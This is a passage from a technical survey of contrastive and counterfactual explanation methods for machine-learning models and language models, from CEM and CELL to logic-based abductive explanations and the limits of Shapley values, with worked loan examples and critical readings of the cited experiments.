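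For the lender's applicant, LIME gave positive weights to late payments and debt. If high debt is the base value, resetting both features removes only the late payments, and the model still rejects her. The same problem arises whenever the base input belongs to the class being explained, because resetting features then moves the applicant's input towards another input of the same class. The low scores do show that one can't get a valid PN from LIME's weights in this way. A comparison with a counterfactual method, such as Wachter and colleagues' search or DiCE, would have been needed to show whether MACEM is a good way to search for PNs.

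MACEM also did better on two measures of whether the methods identified the right features, leading in 19 of 20 comparisons on each. The first measure compared each method's ranking of features with the effect of resetting the top features to their base or original values. The second compared the chosen features with those in an "ideal" PP or PN. This ideal was normally a training example close to the base values, but if MACEM's own answer was closer, that answer became the ideal, so MACEM could be scored against its own answer.

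MACEM can also fail to find an explanation, even when its validity is perfect. When Pedapati and colleagues applied it to neural networks trained on six datasets, it found no PNs for two of them.

A more informative check used decision trees, because one can see which features a tree tests on the way to a decision. In the German Credit and smell data, Dhurandhar and colleagues found that the main PP features matched tests near the top of the tree, and the PN features matched tests near the bottom, for more than 80% of inputs. This makes sense because the smallest change that switches an input's class often affects only the last test or two. PPs may therefore be similar for many people in a class, while PNs depend more on the individual.

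Finally, they asked one expert in finance and one in neuroscience to judge 50 randomly chosen explanations each, without knowing which method had produced them. The table gives the number that the experts considered reasonable:

| Expert and model | PP, MACEM | PP, LIME | PN, MACEM | PN, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, tree | 41 | 34 | 39 | 15 |
| Finance, forest | 44 | 27 | 38 | 19 |
| Neuroscience, tree | 43 | 34 | 40 | 18 |
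| Neuroscience, forest | 41 | 32 | 39 | 20 |

Hiding the method's name improves on the 2018 invoice study. The difference of 7 PPs in the first row could be due to chance, but the differences for PNs are too large for that. LIME's PNs were again the substitutes, though, most of which didn't change the class, and the experts may simply have noticed this. There was also only one expert in each field, so it's unclear whether other experts would agree.

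### Adding to a photograph

Making pixels brighter in a colour image can remove something instead of adding it. For example, a dark object on a white background disappears as its pixel values are raised towards white. *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines addition in terms of attributes that people can name, such as a fringe or make-up. Their method, CEM-MAF, looks for an image in a different class that has more of some attributes and no less of any other.

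The method needs a function gᵢ for each attribute, with a higher score when the attribute is more clearly present. It also needs a generator, a network that turns a short code z into a realistic image x. If the original image is x₀, with code z₀ and class t₀, the PN search minimises

γ Σᵢ max{gᵢ(x₀) − gᵢ(x), 0} + β‖g(x)‖₁ − c·min{maxᵢ≠ₜ₀ [f(x)]ᵢ − [f(x)]ₜ₀, κ} + η‖x₀ − x‖₂² + ν‖z₀ − z‖₂²

- The γ term penalises any attribute whose score falls.
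- The β term penalises the sum of the attribute scores, so that the search adds few attributes.
- The c term rewards a change of class up to a margin of κ, like CEM's hinge loss.
- The η and ν terms keep the new image close to the original, both in its pixels and in its code.

The search runs for 1,000 steps with each of nine values of c.

To find a PP, CEM-MAF divides the image into patches and looks for a small set that is enough to keep the class. It gives each patch a weight between 0 and 1, then restores patches in order of weight until the network predicts the original class. The γ term now penalises attributes that appear in the masked image but not in the original. Hidden patches must still represent "no information", so this part of the method still has the base-value problem.

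### Faces, skin lesions and clothes

Luss and colleagues first explained a network that sorted photographs of celebrities into eight classes by age, sex and whether they were smiling. They trained classifiers for 11 attributes, such as brown hair and high cheekbones. In one example, adding brown hair, make-up and a fringe changed the class from a young smiling man to an old smiling woman. When they required fewer additions, a single one changed the class to a young man who wasn't smiling.

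Another PN turned a woman into a man partly by removing her fringe, which breaks the rule against removing attributes. Luss and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen because the rule is only a penalty. Their settings may have contributed. They report using 100 for both γ and β, although they also tried β = 0 for faces. If both weights are 100, lowering a positive attribute score by 0.1 adds 10 to the γ term and subtracts 10 from the β term, so the two terms together do not penalise removing an attribute.

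The explanations also depend on the accuracy of the attribute classifiers, which ranged from 93.5% for grey hair to 63.7% for an oval face on 1,000 test images. Yet an added oval face appears in two of the five main examples, once to explain why a woman looks young and once to explain why another isn't smiling.

The skin-lesion images had no labelled attributes, so Luss and colleagues trained a network to compress the images and picked out ten of its internal features, which corresponded to size, roundness, darkness and border definition. According to one explanation, an image was classified as a melanoma and not a nevus (a mole) because it was not rounder, which is consistent with melanomas tending to be asymmetrical. But "lighter" counts as an addition in one explanation and "darker" in another. If a change in either direction can be an addition, the rule excludes very little, and a PN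 is again a counterfactual described in terms of attributes.

For clothes and shoes, the absences were easy to understand. For example, the classifier labelled one item a sneaker rather than an ankle boot because it had no heel. But Luss and colleagues admit that the pertinent positives (PPs) gave no visually intuitive explanation.

They compared the PPs with the areas highlighted by LIME and by Grad-CAM, a method that uses a network's gradients to find important regions. The table gives the average number of patches (or pixels, for clothes and shoes) and how often they were enough to keep the class:

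| Images | CEM-MAF | LIME | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 16.0 (100%) | 75.1 (30%) | 17.6 (30%) |
| Skin lesions | 66.7 (100%) | 108.3 (100%) | 95.6 (50%) |
| Clothes | 62.7 (100%) | 226.2 (90%) | 344.0 (100%) |
| Shoes | 15.7 (100%) | 194.1 (100%) | 202.3 (100%) |

CEM-MAF needed fewer patches or pixels on every dataset. Its 100% is guaranteed because it keeps adding patches until the class is right. The other percentages are all multiples of ten, and Luss and colleagues show about ten images for each dataset, so these results may come from very small samples. Participants in a 200-person study found the PNs somewhat more useful than the PPs.

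A small PP can still reveal a problem with the model. The lesion network needed only a single patch to recognise a nevus. Luss and colleagues attribute this to a heavy bias in the data, and suggest using very small PPs to find classifiers that developers should reassess before deployment.

### From local explanations to a readable model

Someone with many local explanations may want to combine them into a picture of the whole model. A common approach is to train a small decision tree to imitate the black box, but the tree may disagree with the black box's explanations even when it predicts the same class. Pedapati and colleagues instead built the tree from the explanations. Their method has four steps:

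1. Use MACEM to find a PP and a PN for each training input.
2. Turn each pair into a clause, a list of conditions that must all hold. In the earlier loan example, if the base value is 50,000 for salary and below 20,000 for debt, the clause is roughly "debt above 20,000 and salary below 70,000".
3. Round these limits to a grid and add limits on the other side, so that the clause applies only to people fairly similar to the original applicant.
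4. Record which clauses each training input satisfies, and train a small tree on this record.

They also defined local consistency, which measures agreement with the black box on three inputs at once. The tree must give the original input and its PP the black box's class, and give the PN a different class. Local consistency is the share of inputs for which all three conditions hold. Here it is for four ways of training a tree:

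| Dataset | Original data | Black box's predictions | Original data plus PPs and PNs | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky survey | 31.1% | 33.6% | 3.9% | 48.8% |
| Credit card | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.0% | 7.0% |
| Magic (astronomy) | 54.0% | 56.0% | 57.2% | 56.8% |
| Diabetes | 62.0% | 64.6% | 58.9% | 68.8% |
| Waveform | 12.5% | 5.5% | 7.0% | 19.6% |
| Breast cancer | 18.8% | 22.5% | 5.9% | 50.1% |

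The clauses gave the highest consistency on five of the six datasets. The trees' accuracy was within two percentage points of that of trees trained on the original data, but between 2 and 12 points below that of the neural networks they imitated. For Magic and diabetes, where MACEM found no PNs, the measure covers only the other two conditions, so high scores are easier to achieve. On the credit-card data, even the best tree failed at least one condition for 93% of inputs, so it would be a poor guide to the black box's individual decisions.

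Pedapati and colleagues describe the result as transparent and reasonably easy to read, but a person would struggle to check a single branch, even if the tree has only a few. The top four clauses for the sky survey each set limits on nine features, and the most important clause for breast cancer sets limits on 30.

### The AI Explainability 360 toolkit

IBM released AI Explainability 360 in 2019 to make CEM and other methods available to people who hadn't worked on them. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, argue that people need different explanations of the same system. They illustrate this with a bank:

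- An applicant whose loan the bank rejected wants to know why and what to change, so CEM is suitable.
- A loan officer who wants to check a recommendation can use ProtoDash, which finds similar past customers.
- An executive interested in the model's overall behaviour can use ProfWeight, which uses a complex network to improve a simpler model.

The first release contained eight methods: these three, CEM-MAF, two that learn short rules, one that learns from explanations written by people, and one that finds features in images. By 2021 the toolkit also contained LIME and SHAP. MACEM is not listed in either version. Arya and colleagues classify the toolkit's version of CEM as white-box, meaning it needs access to the model's internals.

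The toolkit also returns to the assumption that 0 means absent when it computes CEM's importance scores. For a feature with value x in the PP and standard deviation σ, the score is 1 − exp(−|x|/σ). An age of 40 with a standard deviation of 10 gets a score of 0.98, even if 40 is the median age. To avoid this, users have to shift the data so that 0 is a sensible base value.

The toolkit also includes two measures of explanation quality. One of them, faithfulness, resets each feature to its base value in turn and tests whether resetting the most important features lowers the predicted class's probability most. The measure is a correlation between each feature's importance and the probability after its reset. For the lender's applicant, with all base values at 0, no single reset changes the output, so the correlation can't be computed.

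In *AI Explainability 360*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2021) looked back on the toolkit's first two years. By September 2021 people had downloaded it more than 26,000 times from the Python package index, and the LF AI & Data Foundation, an open-source organisation, had accepted it as a project. One financial institution used the toolkit to answer four questions about its models. It used LIME and SHAP to answer "What features drove a decision for a certain input?", and CEM to find which features could be minimally changed to alter the decision.

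In another case, a company's IT division used CEM to explain why a model had put customer complaints in the wrong category. The division's experts judged about 80% of the explanations reasonable, compared with 40% for an earlier method similar to LIME. Arya and colleagues don't report how many complaints or experts this comparison included.

The IBM team used one of the toolkit's rule-learning methods, not CEM, for its entry in FICO's competition to explain credit decisions. The method produced a model with only two rules, each with three conditions. The model was 72% accurate, compared with about 74% for the best models of any kind, and it won first place in a test of how well and how quickly data scientists could predict the model's output from its explanations.

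## From text classifiers to language models

Suppose the lender had applied a classifier to a letter from the rejected applicant. CEM and MACEM search by changing values slightly, but no word is a small step away from "debt", and deleting a word can leave a sentence that nobody would write. Absence is also ambiguous in text, because a word can be deleted, blanked out or replaced. Almost every word in the language is absent from any given letter, so a search for pertinent negatives has a very large number of candidates.

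Martens and Provost avoided some of these problems by only deleting words and using classifiers that ignored word order. Edits that have to read naturally are harder to make. In *Let the CAT out of the bag* (2021), Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues, including Dhurandhar and Luss, point out that people overlook small flaws in a generated image but easily notice them in a text. Their method extends the attribute idea of CEM-MAF to text.

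### Masking words and filling the gaps

The method, called CAT, returns an edited text that the classifier puts in a different class, along with a list of the topics the edit added or removed. In one example, a classifier that sorts news headlines into world, business, sports and sci-tech put "Many technologies may be a waste of time and money, researcher says" in sci-tech. Replacing "technologies" with "jobs" changed the class to business. Replacing "time" with "investment" also did, but Chemmengath and colleagues consider that edit less informative because the headline is still about technologies.

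CAT searches in four steps:

1. Rank the words by their influence on the class, using an attribution method such as Integrated Gradients.
2. Replace an influential word with a blank, or insert a blank next to it.
3. Let BERT, a language model that guesses hidden words from the words on both sides, fill the blank. Keep its k likeliest suggestions.
4. Score the resulting texts, keep the best ones, and repeat if one edit isn't enough.

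Step 1 uses attribution to speed up the search for a counterfactual. Chemmengath and colleagues describe CAT as a black-box method, but Integrated Gradients requires access to the model's gradients, so someone with only query access would have to rank the words another way.

The score in step 4 is

maxᵢ |ζᵢ(x′) − ζᵢ(x)| − βn + λ·maxⱼ≠ᵧ {[f(x′)]ⱼ − [f(x)]ᵧ} + ηp(x′) − νd(x′, x)

Here x is the original text, x′ the edited one and y the original class. Each ζᵢ is a separate classifier that measures how strongly a text relates to a topic, such as medicine or hockey. The first term rewards a large change in the score of at least one topic, and n counts the topics whose scores change by more than a threshold τ. The λ term rewards a high score for another class. The last two terms favour fluent texts and few edits. The language model measures p, and d is the number of words inserted, deleted or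 replaced.

The chosen weights counteract the first term. With β = 3, each topic that crosses the threshold subtracts 3 points, while the first term adds at most 1 if the topic scores are probabilities. The formula therefore gives higher values to edits that leave every topic score roughly unchanged.

Chemmengath and colleagues trained classifiers for 42 topics on two other collections of texts. In a headline about the file-sharing company Kazaa, CAT replaced "File" with "Salary", which changed the news model's prediction from sci-tech to sports. According to the topic classifiers, the edit added hockey, baseball and things for sale, and removed arts, Windows and cryptography. Chemmengath and colleagues infer that the news model now considers Kazaa a sports team. However, the news model doesn't use the topic classifiers, so their scores describe how the edit changed the text and don't show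 that the news model responded to those topics.

On 500 texts from each of four datasets, every CAT edit changed the class. Of two earlier methods, Generate Your Counterfactuals (GYC) changed the class for 42% to 72% of texts on the three datasets where it worked at all, and Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE) for 81% to 100%. CAT also made fewer edits, equal to 7% to 23% of the words, compared with 25% to 42% for MICE and 40% to 52% for GYC.

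In two user studies, 75 volunteers with backgrounds in data science, engineering or business analytics saw a headline, an edited version and the class of the edited version. They then guessed the class of the original. People guessed better with CAT than with GYC or MICE, and rated CAT easier to understand. Chemmengath and colleagues attribute CAT's advantage to its topics, but in the first study CAT without topics also clearly beat GYC, so part of the advantage must come from the edits themselves. Each method was tested on only five or seven randomly chosen headlines, so an easy batch could have helped one of them. The studies also had no group without explanations, although people can often guess a headline's class just by reading it.

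CAT chooses the foil itself, whereas GYC and MICE need the user to name one. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) tested how much naming the foil matters. They gave people 100 short biographies and asked them to mark the words that explained why the person was, for example, a nurse, or a nurse rather than a physician. People marked eight words on average without a foil and four with one. But people who answered different questions agreed on which words to mark about as much as people who answered the same question. The classifiers' attributions also changed little when they were computed for the difference between two classes' scores instead of for one class's score.

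Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively, which counts against Miller's first finding. But their task could reveal only part of a contrastive explanation, because an annotator can highlight "surgery" in a surgeon's biography but not the absence of "dental".

### A score in place of a class

A chatbot's response has no class to change. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, therefore let the user choose a score that compares two responses. Their method, CELL, looks for the smallest edit to the prompt that makes the new response differ enough from the old one:

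minimise f(x₀, x) subject to g(x₀, LLM(x₀), LLM(x)) ≥ δ

Here x₀ is the original prompt, x is the edited one, and LLM(x) is the language model's response to x. f counts the pieces of the prompt that CELL has blanked out and refilled, g measures the difference between the responses, and δ is the required difference. Unlike CEM, CELL doesn't restrict edits to additions, and it doesn't return a pertinent positive.

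Luss and colleagues use two main scores:

- **Contradiction:** a second model estimates the probability p₂ that the new response contradicts the original, and the probability p₁ that the original contradicts itself. The score is p₂ − p₁.
- **Preference:** a model trained to predict which response people find more helpful gives each a probability. The score is the difference between them, so if the original gets 0.7 and the new response 0.3, the score is 0.4.

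In one example, a user asks Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, about right-wing conservatism, and it responds that political trends are complex. When the prompt mentions only conservatism, the response takes the opposite view, so CELL identifies "right-wing" as the words that made the difference. In another, the model gives an informative answer when asked about the most important part of its job, but not when asked about the worst part.

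### Searching word by word or within a budget

The simpler version, m-CELL, resembles CAT. It splits the prompt into n pieces of one or more words, refills each in turn, and queries the language model every time. If no response scores high enough, it keeps the best edit and tries the remaining n − 1 pieces. (The printed pseudocode compares each new response with the one from the previous round, not with the original. Taken literally, a response found in a later round need not contradict the original one.)

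In the worst case this takes n(n + 1)/2 queries, which is 210 for a prompt of 20 words and 80,200 for a document of 400 words.

CELL's main version works within a fixed number of queries, B. It adapts a search that Dhurandhar and others designed to find regions where an explanation stays valid. Each round starts from several edited prompts, called seeds. Some are new edits of the original and others build on earlier edits, so the search can follow promising edits while still trying others. CELL tries a few further edits of each seed and keeps the best results as new seeds. It then halves the number of seeds and tries more edits of each.

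For example, suppose B = 1,000 and the algorithm uses base-2 logarithms. Starting from eight seeds, CELL tries four edits of each, then eight edits of each of the four best results, then 16 edits of each of the two best. Each stage uses 32 queries. The search stops when a response reaches δ or the budget runs out.

Luss and colleagues tested both versions on 500 prompts from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of questions with a moral side, and explained responses from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The table shows how often each search reached δ when the pieces were two words long, followed by the number of edits as a share of the prompt's words:

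| Score | Model | m-CELL | CELL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 8B | 90%, 0.19 | 95%, 0.21 |
| Preference | 70B | 89%, 0.17 | 95%, 0.22 |
| Contradiction | 8B | 59%, 0.25 | 71%, 0.26 |
| Contradiction | 70B | 66%, 0.24 | 79%, 0.25 |

The budgeted search succeeded more often with slightly larger edits. It still found no contradiction for a fifth to a third of the prompts. Some responses may be too vague to contradict, and others may not depend on the wording of the prompt.

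The models also had to summarise 500 news articles. The score here combined the similarity of the prompts with the dissimilarity of the summaries. The number of queries CELL used levelled off as the articles grew longer, while m-CELL, which was limited to two minutes per explanation, was no longer competitive.

### What the judge model measured

Luss and colleagues compared CELL with a simple alternative, asking Llama 3.1 8B to edit the prompt so that the new response would contradict the original response. They used Prometheus 2, a language model trained to evaluate text, rather than people to judge which edited prompt was closer in meaning to the original prompt. Across seven settings of temperature, which controls how random the responses are, Prometheus 2 chose CELL's prompt in 51% to 61% of cases and the alternative in 36% to 48%. At one temperature the split was 50.6% to 47.6%, a difference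 well within chance for 500 prompts.

A separate classifier labeled 75% to 85% of CELL's responses as contradicting the original response, compared with 12% to 15% for the alternative. But CELL searched until a similar classifier labeled a response as contradictory, while the alternative had only one try.

The judge compared only the wording of the prompts, so its preferences can't show whether the explanation identifies what the response depended on or helps a person understand the model better. Luss and colleagues argue that the task from the CAT study doesn't work for language models, because people can't predict a model's response. But people could try to predict whether a given edit would reverse the response, which would be a more relevant test.

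A more basic problem is that a language model can give contradictory responses to the same prompt. CELL's contradiction rate was higher at high temperatures than at low ones, as one would expect if some contradictions arose by chance. The reference value p₁ doesn't correct for this, because it comes from comparing the original response with itself, not with a second response to the same prompt.

### When the same prompt gives different responses

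Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, account for random variation in responses by running every prompt several times. A classifier checks each response for some characteristic, such as toxic language, and a user-chosen rule combines the results into one score. As in Martens and Provost's work on web pages, an explanation is a minimal set, in this case of words or sentences in the prompt that together move the score across a threshold when masked.

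In the introductory example, GPT-2, an early language model, is given the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times. The stories vary, but their average sentiment is negative. Without "horrible", the average becomes positive, although many stories are still negative. "Horrible" therefore explains the negative average, but it would not be a sufficient explanation for a user who wanted to know how to make negative stories very rare.

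Goethals and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B, a smaller open model. In one study, the models continued news headlines, and a classifier labelled the resulting articles as left, centre or right. A headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Trump to a debate led to right-leaning articles in 8 of 10 runs for both models. For OLMo, masking "Trump" reduced this to 0, which seems reasonable, but masking "to" reduced it to 1. The underscores that replace a masked word are themselves unusual input, so they may have caused this drop, rather than the missing word. Choosing a mask therefore involves the same difficulty as choosing a base value.

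The choice of threshold also matters for rare behaviour. One prompt produced toxic text in 6 of 100 runs of OLMo, and an explanation had to bring that down to fewer than 5 runs. If the true rate is 6%, another 100 runs of the unchanged prompt would meet this condition about 28% of the time. Masking "call" or "Confederate" left no toxic responses, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

A better test is whether the words matter in new prompts. Goethals and colleagues took the 20 words that featured most strongly in OLMo's explanations and chose 100 unused headlines that contained many of them. These headlines led to right-leaning articles in 49.8% of runs, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. Replacing the words with synonyms lowered the share to 31.4%. The result for toxicity was weaker. New prompts built from words in the explanations produced toxic text 3.0% of the time, compared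 with 2.3% for prompts built from words picked at random from the same toxic prompts.

The method can't explain a model's default behaviour. If a model leans right whatever the prompt, no masking will cross the threshold.

### Scoring the parts of a prompt

Attribution methods must also turn text into a number. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adapts LIME and SHAP for this purpose. Its method, MExGen, scores the parts of a text that a language model is asked to summarise or answer questions about. Luss and Dhurandhar also worked on the method, and the code is part of ICX360, an open-source toolkit from IBM.

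If the model's probabilities are available, MExGen uses the average log probability of the original response, given the altered text. With query access alone, it measures how similar the new response is to the original. In one example, the text is a short biography of Beyoncé and the question is where she was born. Dropping the phrase about her rise to fame leaves the answer unchanged, with a score of 1.0. Dropping "and raised" as well changes the answer slightly and lowers the score to 0.4. If only the sentence about her profession remains, the response is that the answer is not in the text, and the score is 0.01.

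MExGen reduces the number of queries in two ways. It first scores large units such as sentences, then divides only the most important ones into phrases and words. Its version of LIME also uses five or ten altered texts per unit instead of LIME's default of thousands. This version drops only a few units at a time, which keeps the altered texts close to the original.

CELL produces an edited prompt that anyone can enter to see the response change, but the edit may be one of many that would work. MExGen estimates how much the response depends on each part of the text, but doesn't provide an edit that would reverse it. In tests on summaries and question answering, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that MExGen identified the influential parts better than earlier attribution methods, and better than asking the language models, including DeepSeek-V3, to rank the parts themselves.

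### Asking the model for its own counterfactual

One could also skip the search and ask a language model what would have changed its answer. If it rated a patient with a blood pressure of 135 as high-risk, it might reply that it would have rated the patient low-risk at 110. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether such statements are true in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*.

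They used three small prediction tasks: income from age and education, house prices from four features, and heart disease from four features. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so they could find a model's decision boundary exactly by having it classify every input. They then asked the model to change each input so that it would give the other answer. The changed input, or counterfactual, was valid if the model did give the other answer when they entered it in a new conversation. They also measured excess distance, how much farther a valid counterfactual lay from the original input than the closest valid one, on a scale where 1 is the full span of the data.

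With no further instructions, the seven models nearly always gave valid counterfactuals, but the changes were far too large. OpenAI's o3 gave valid counterfactuals in 100% of cases on all three tasks, with average excess distances of 0.16, 0.42 and 0.50. When it had to turn a cheap house into an expensive one, it chose the largest possible value for every feature 46% of the time. Such a house is clearly expensive, so the counterfactual reveals very little about where o3's boundary between cheap and expensive lies.

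Asking for the smallest possible change produced the opposite error. On the income task, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. Only about 40% of o3's answers were valid, though those were now very close to the boundary. On average, the models found the closest counterfactual in 14.9% of cases, up from 2.9%, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

| Request | Average validity, income task | Closest counterfactual found, all tasks |
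|---|---|---|
| Change the input so that the answer changes | 97% | 2.9% |
| Make the smallest such change | 36% | 14.9% |

Random variation in the answers explains little of this. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under every wording. Results were similar when they used other distance measures and when they reworded each request for a counterfactual 20 times. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current models. However, the more capable models tested were not consistently better.

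*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also judges such explanations by how small the edit is and whether it changes the model's answer. It adds a third measure, the overlap between the edited words and the words people marked as evidence. High overlap makes an explanation more plausible to a reader, but only a changed answer confirms that it is true of the model. The doctor in the example can check for a changed answer with one query, by entering a blood pressure of 110 in a new conversation. Finding out whether 130 would have been enough takes more queries.

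## Proving that features suffice or are needed

A single query can confirm that a patient's rating changes at a blood pressure of 110, but not that a feature fixes the rating whatever values the other features take, because that claim covers every possible input. Joao Marques-Silva, Alexey Ignatiev, Nina Narodytska and others think such claims should be proved rather than inferred from samples, at least where errors have serious consequences. They use automated reasoning tools to establish that features are sufficient or necessary in the exact logical sense. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, objects that the popular methods can give the same explanation for a rejected loan application and an approved one.

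The rejected applicant's pertinent positive (PP), "late payments", has this fault, since the lender approves some people with late payments because they have a guarantor.

### Abductive and contrastive explanations

Let v be the input and c its class. A set of features X is sufficient if

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then f(x) = c

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set from which no feature can be removed. It answers the question "Why this class?". A contrastive explanation answers "Why not another class?". It is a set Y, again with nothing to spare, for which

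for some input x: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and f(x) ≠ c

Suppose we hold constant the rejected applicant's late payments (L) and lack of a guarantor (G). The lender then rejects her with or without the debt (D). Neither L nor G alone guarantees rejection, so {L, G} is an abductive explanation. The other is {D, G}. The contrastive explanations are {G} and {L, D}, which correspond to adding a guarantor and to clearing both the late payments and the debt.

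The set {L, G} includes both the presence of late payments and the absence of a guarantor, which the contrastive explanations method (CEM) splits between a pertinent positive (PP) and a pertinent negative (PN). It needs no base values, because G = 0 is a value like any other. For the applicant with late payments and a guarantor, CEM gave an empty PP and no PN, but the abductive explanation is {G}, the guarantor that got her the loan. For the applicant with none of the three features, it is {L, D}, meaning no late payments and no debt.

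Ignatiev, Narodytska, Nicholas Asher and Marques-Silva showed in 2020 that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. A hitting set of a family of sets contains at least one member of each set in the family. If the contrastive explanations are {G} and {L, D}, a hitting set must contain G and either L or D, so the abductive explanations are {L, G} and {D, G}. A sufficient set must hit every contrastive explanation, because otherwise one could change the class without changing any feature in the sufficient set. Conversely, if a set hits every contrastive explanation, no change outside it can alter the class.

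A feature therefore appears in some abductive explanation if and only if it appears in some contrastive one. Researchers in this school call such a feature relevant to the decision, and any other feature irrelevant.

### Computing an explanation one feature at a time

Adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. To find an abductive explanation, one can therefore start with all the features and try to free them one by one:

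1. Free a feature, so that it may take any value.
2. Ask whether any input that agrees with v on the remaining features gets a different class.
3. If there is none, leave the feature free. Otherwise, fix it again.
4. Repeat for the next feature.

If the method tests the rejected applicant's features in the order L, D, G, it drops the late payments (L), because debt (D) and the missing guarantor (G) still guarantee rejection. It must keep the other two, so the result is {D, G}. Testing D first would have given {L, G}. The method needs only one pass, and no feature can be removed from the set it finds, but another sufficient set may have fewer features.

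Step 2 is hard in general but easy for monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature never lowers the class, because one only has to test the freed features at their lowest and highest values. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, give the example of a model that grades students. The final score is the larger of the project mark and a weighted average of the quiz (30%), exam (60%) and homework (10%), and a score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. One student has 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for the homework and 8 for the project. Raising the quiz mark to 10 would lift the average to 9.5 and the grade to an A, so the quiz mark must stay fixed. The exam and homework marks can then vary freely, because the average never exceeds 8.5 and the project mark keeps the score at 8 or more. Because a project mark of 10 would earn an A, that mark must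 also stay fixed, and the explanation is "quiz 5 and project 8".

The student can learn little about other marks from exact values like these. Izza and colleagues therefore widen each value into a range, as far as the guarantee allows. Any quiz mark up to 6.6 with a project mark between 7 and 8.8 also guarantees a B.

For other models, step 2 uses a solver, a program that searches for an input satisfying a set of logical or arithmetic constraints. The solver needs the model written out as such constraints. Someone with only query access would have to try every possible input, which is practical only for very small models like the lender's. If someone can vouch that the model is monotonic, query access is enough without trying every input.

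Marques-Silva reports that computing one explanation takes polynomial time for decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and monotonic classifiers. He thinks decision trees need explaining even though people can read them. In a tree that classifies tic-tac-toe positions, one path tests five squares, but two of them are enough to determine the class.

A guarantee over every input can also require more features than necessary. If nobody with late payments ever applied with a guarantor, "late payments" would be enough in practice, but the definition would still require G. Researchers have extended the definitions to exclude impossible inputs, but someone must specify which inputs are impossible.

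### How hard the search can get

For a random forest, it can be hard to find any input of the desired class, let alone a close one. Marques-Silva's proof uses the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies all n clauses of a logical formula. No known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. In the proof, each clause becomes a tree that outputs 1 if the clause holds, and another n − 1 trees always output 0. The majority vote is then 1 only if all n clause trees output 1, so any input of class 1 satisfies the formula.

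Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, collected the known results and added new ones. Among them are:

| Model | Counterfactual within a given distance | Sufficient set of a given size |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | polynomial | polynomial |
| Neural network with ReLU units | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Ensemble of linear classifiers | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

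Neural networks commonly use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably even harder than NP-complete ones. One query is enough to check a proposed counterfactual, but checking a proposed sufficient set requires ruling out every counterexample.

Artelt and colleagues treat small sufficient sets of features as one kind of semifactual, since the other features could have been different without affecting the class. Their formula sets those other features to a default value, which would describe a pertinent positive, but they explain it as requiring the class to stay the same whatever values those features take. Another kind of semifactual changes the input as much as possible without changing the class. Finding it takes polynomial time for linear classifiers and is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

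Their new theorems show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a counterfactual whose value of Wachter and colleagues' objective is within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best one, for any polynomial p, where n is the size of the model. This holds for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, averages of decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, assuming yes/no inputs and P ≠ NP. The theorems don't cover continuous features, and Artelt and colleagues found no complexity results for counterfactuals that use a causal model.

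These are worst-case results. Marques-Silva points out that modern solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables, even though the problem is NP-complete. He also reports that researchers computed formal explanations for random forests faster than heuristic ones. However, in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) find that constraint solving takes too much computation for these methods to scale to state-of-the-art models.

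Artelt and colleagues suggest settling for a reasonable counterfactual instead of the closest one. A rejected applicant loses little if the change is small enough to be useful, because she can still check with one query whether it works. However, a smaller change might also have worked. An abductive explanation found by a shortcut would lose its guarantee, which is the main reason for computing it.

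### Can Shapley values mislead about relevance?

SHAP and abductive explanations can use the same numbers differently. In the lender's SHAP calculation with independent features, the expected output for a set of known features is the share of matching inputs that the model rejects. The abductive explanations are the smallest sets for which this share is 1, while SHAP averages the changes in the share as features are added.

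*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that even exact Shapley values can be wrong in four ways. An irrelevant feature can get a non-zero value, a relevant feature can get zero, an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one, and the first two errors can occur together.

Suppose a second lender approves all its existing customers, and approves a new customer (N) only with a job (J), savings (S) and a clean payment history (P):

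f = (J and S and P) or not N

An applicant is new and has J, S and P, so the lender approves her. Her only abductive explanation is {J, S, P}, since these guarantee approval for both new and existing customers. Losing any one of the three would get her rejected. Being a new customer is irrelevant, because it appears in neither kind of explanation.

Let each feature be 1 half the time, independently of the others. The average output is 9/16. In a random order, N is equally likely to arrive after none, one, two or three of the other features, and it changes the expected output by −7/16, −3/8, −1/4 and 0 respectively. Its SHAP value is the average of these changes:

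φ_N = −17/64 ≈ −0.27

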